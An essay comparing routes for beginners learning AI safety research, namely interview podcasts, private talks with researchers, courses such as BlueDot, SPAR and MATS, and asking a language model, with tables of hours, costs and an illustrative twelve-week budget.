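The simplest alternative to a podcast is a private, unrecorded conversation with a researcher. Akash wrote on the EA Forum about trying to develop an inside view of AI safety research, and he asked nearly everyone he spoke to the same four questions. He first asked what they were working on and how it would help produce aligned AI. He then asked them to explain the alignment problem and their work on it as if to a bright high-school student, which often got him a clearer answer. His third question was what would happen next if their whole research programme succeeded. Finally, he asked what they looked for in promising researchers besides intelligence.

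If Akash could keep only one question, he would keep the one about success. Suppose a researcher is building a tool to detect lies in a language model. If the tool works, somebody still has to run it on the most advanced systems, and a company has to be willing to delay a release when the tool finds something. A newcomer who asks about those steps learns what the research depends on and whether the researcher has thought about it.

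All four questions would work on a podcast. Recording mainly helps the learner get the conversation, since a researcher may decline an hour with a stranger but accept if several hundred people will hear it. That argument is weaker for a new show with no listeners. Recording also commits the learner to a date and leaves something a future employer can listen to.

However, researchers are likely to be more careful in public. Few will say on a podcast that a colleague's research agenda is hopeless or that a certain team is badly managed, which a newcomer deciding where to apply would want to know. Publishing also adds about five hours of editing and checking per episode, based on Gooen's figures and assuming machine transcription. An hour spent finding out why their experiment failed would help a beginner most, but it would make a dull episode, and in private the beginner can share the code.

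### Three other podcasts

Some learners have considered podcasting without guests. In *New Podcast*, a recent engineering and philosophy graduate who hoped to advise policymakers on science announced a plan for a show with the working title "X-Risk Upskill". After each book or course, the graduate would write and record a summary of about thirty minutes. Even without an audience, the graduate expected to gain motivation to do the work, a better understanding from having to teach the material, and practice in communicating science.

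Kobayashi's research on preparing to teach gives some support to the second of these. But nobody on a solo show can tell the host that a summary is wrong, unless an expert happens to be listening. One commenter suggested beginning with an existing AI safety course, and another recommended publishing only the scripts if the author might not keep the podcast going. The announcement came before the first episode, so it is evidence only of what a learner hoped to gain.

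Jacob Haimes's *Into AI Safety* did keep going. He published an interview every five or six weeks from May 2025 until *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor* (Audible, 2025) on 29 December. His guests included an organiser from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued against the idea that self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence. Haimes had also facilitated a course for BlueDot, and he interviewed its first employee, Li-Lian Ang, whom he calls a good friend. In autumn 2025 he was asking listeners for money through Patreon to make the work more sustainable. His record shows that a small podcast can last, but not how much he learned from interviewing rather than from teaching the course.

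Daniel Filan's AXRP, which began in December 2020, is the most technical of the three. Filan questions researchers about their papers, and other people have done much of the editing and transcription. He was already a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley when he started, so he could judge a paper's methods before interviewing its author. A newcomer without a mentor is still trying to acquire that skill. Beginners can learn a lot by reading AXRP transcripts alongside the papers, but should not expect to interview researchers as Filan does within a few months.

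### Asking a language model

A learner can now ask an AI model about a paper at any hour, including questions that would be embarrassing to ask on a podcast. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), how much this helps probably depends on the learner's expertise, the task and how much of the work the AI does.

The paper cites a 2026 study by Contractor and Reves, in which people who asked AI for explanations later did as well or better without it. It leaves open whether people who hand the work over to AI retain less. It seems sensible for a podcast host to write a summary first and then have the model criticise it. If the model writes the summary and the questions, the host skips the part of the preparation most likely to teach them something.

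### The routes side by side

The hours for podcasts and private conversations in this table include ten hours of reading for each guest.

| | Podcast | Private conversations | Reading partner | BlueDot course | SPAR | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | Depends on guests | Depends on researchers | One text in depth | Broad survey | Mostly assumed | Some seminars |
| Correction of own work | Rare | If the researcher agrees | From a peer | Mostly in discussion | From a mentor | From a mentor, weekly |
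| Research experience | None | None | Little | None without the sprint | Part-time project | Full-time project |
| Contacts | Guests | Researchers | One partner | About 8 peers, a facilitator | Mentor | Mentors, about 120 fellows |
| Evidence for employers | Recordings | None | A published review, if any | Certificate | Project | Research, reference |
| Hours | About 20 per episode | About 15 each | 27–36 of discussion, plus reading | 30 | Roughly 60–240 | 400–480 |
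| Money | Costs about $300 per episode | Free | Free | Free | Unpaid | Pays $19,200 |
| Getting in | Guests must agree | Researchers must agree | Partner must agree | By application | 13–33% accepted | 5.7% offered a place |

### An illustration with 120 hours

The budgets below are for a hypothetical beginner who can program, has no mentor and can spare ten hours a week for twelve weeks. They are illustrative and untested. They are based on 19.5 hours for an episode with serious reading, including five for editing and the transcript.

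| | Episodes only | Course, project and 3 episodes | Course, project and 4 private talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | – | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Project | – | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Reading, preparation and conversation | 87 hours | 43.5 hours | 58 hours |
| Editing and transcripts | 30 hours | 15 hours | – |
| Left over | 3 hours | 6.5 hours | 7 hours |
| Money | $1,800 | $900 | – |

A beginner who only makes episodes would finish with six recordings and six new acquaintances. That would be sensible for somebody who wants to work in communication, and BlueDot Impact has grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for journalists, writers and creators. But the beginner would have done no research, and would have interviewed the first guests before learning the basics.

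Either mixed plan should suit a would-be researcher better. The beginner takes the course first, to learn enough to choose a paper and follow it. They then try to reproduce one of its results, in BlueDot's sprint if they get a place and alone if they don't, and arrange to talk to one of the paper's authors near the end. By then they can ask why their result differed from the paper's, and the author has some of their work to criticise. The appointment also helps them finish, which only half of the participants in BlueDot's 2024 course did, even with a group around them.
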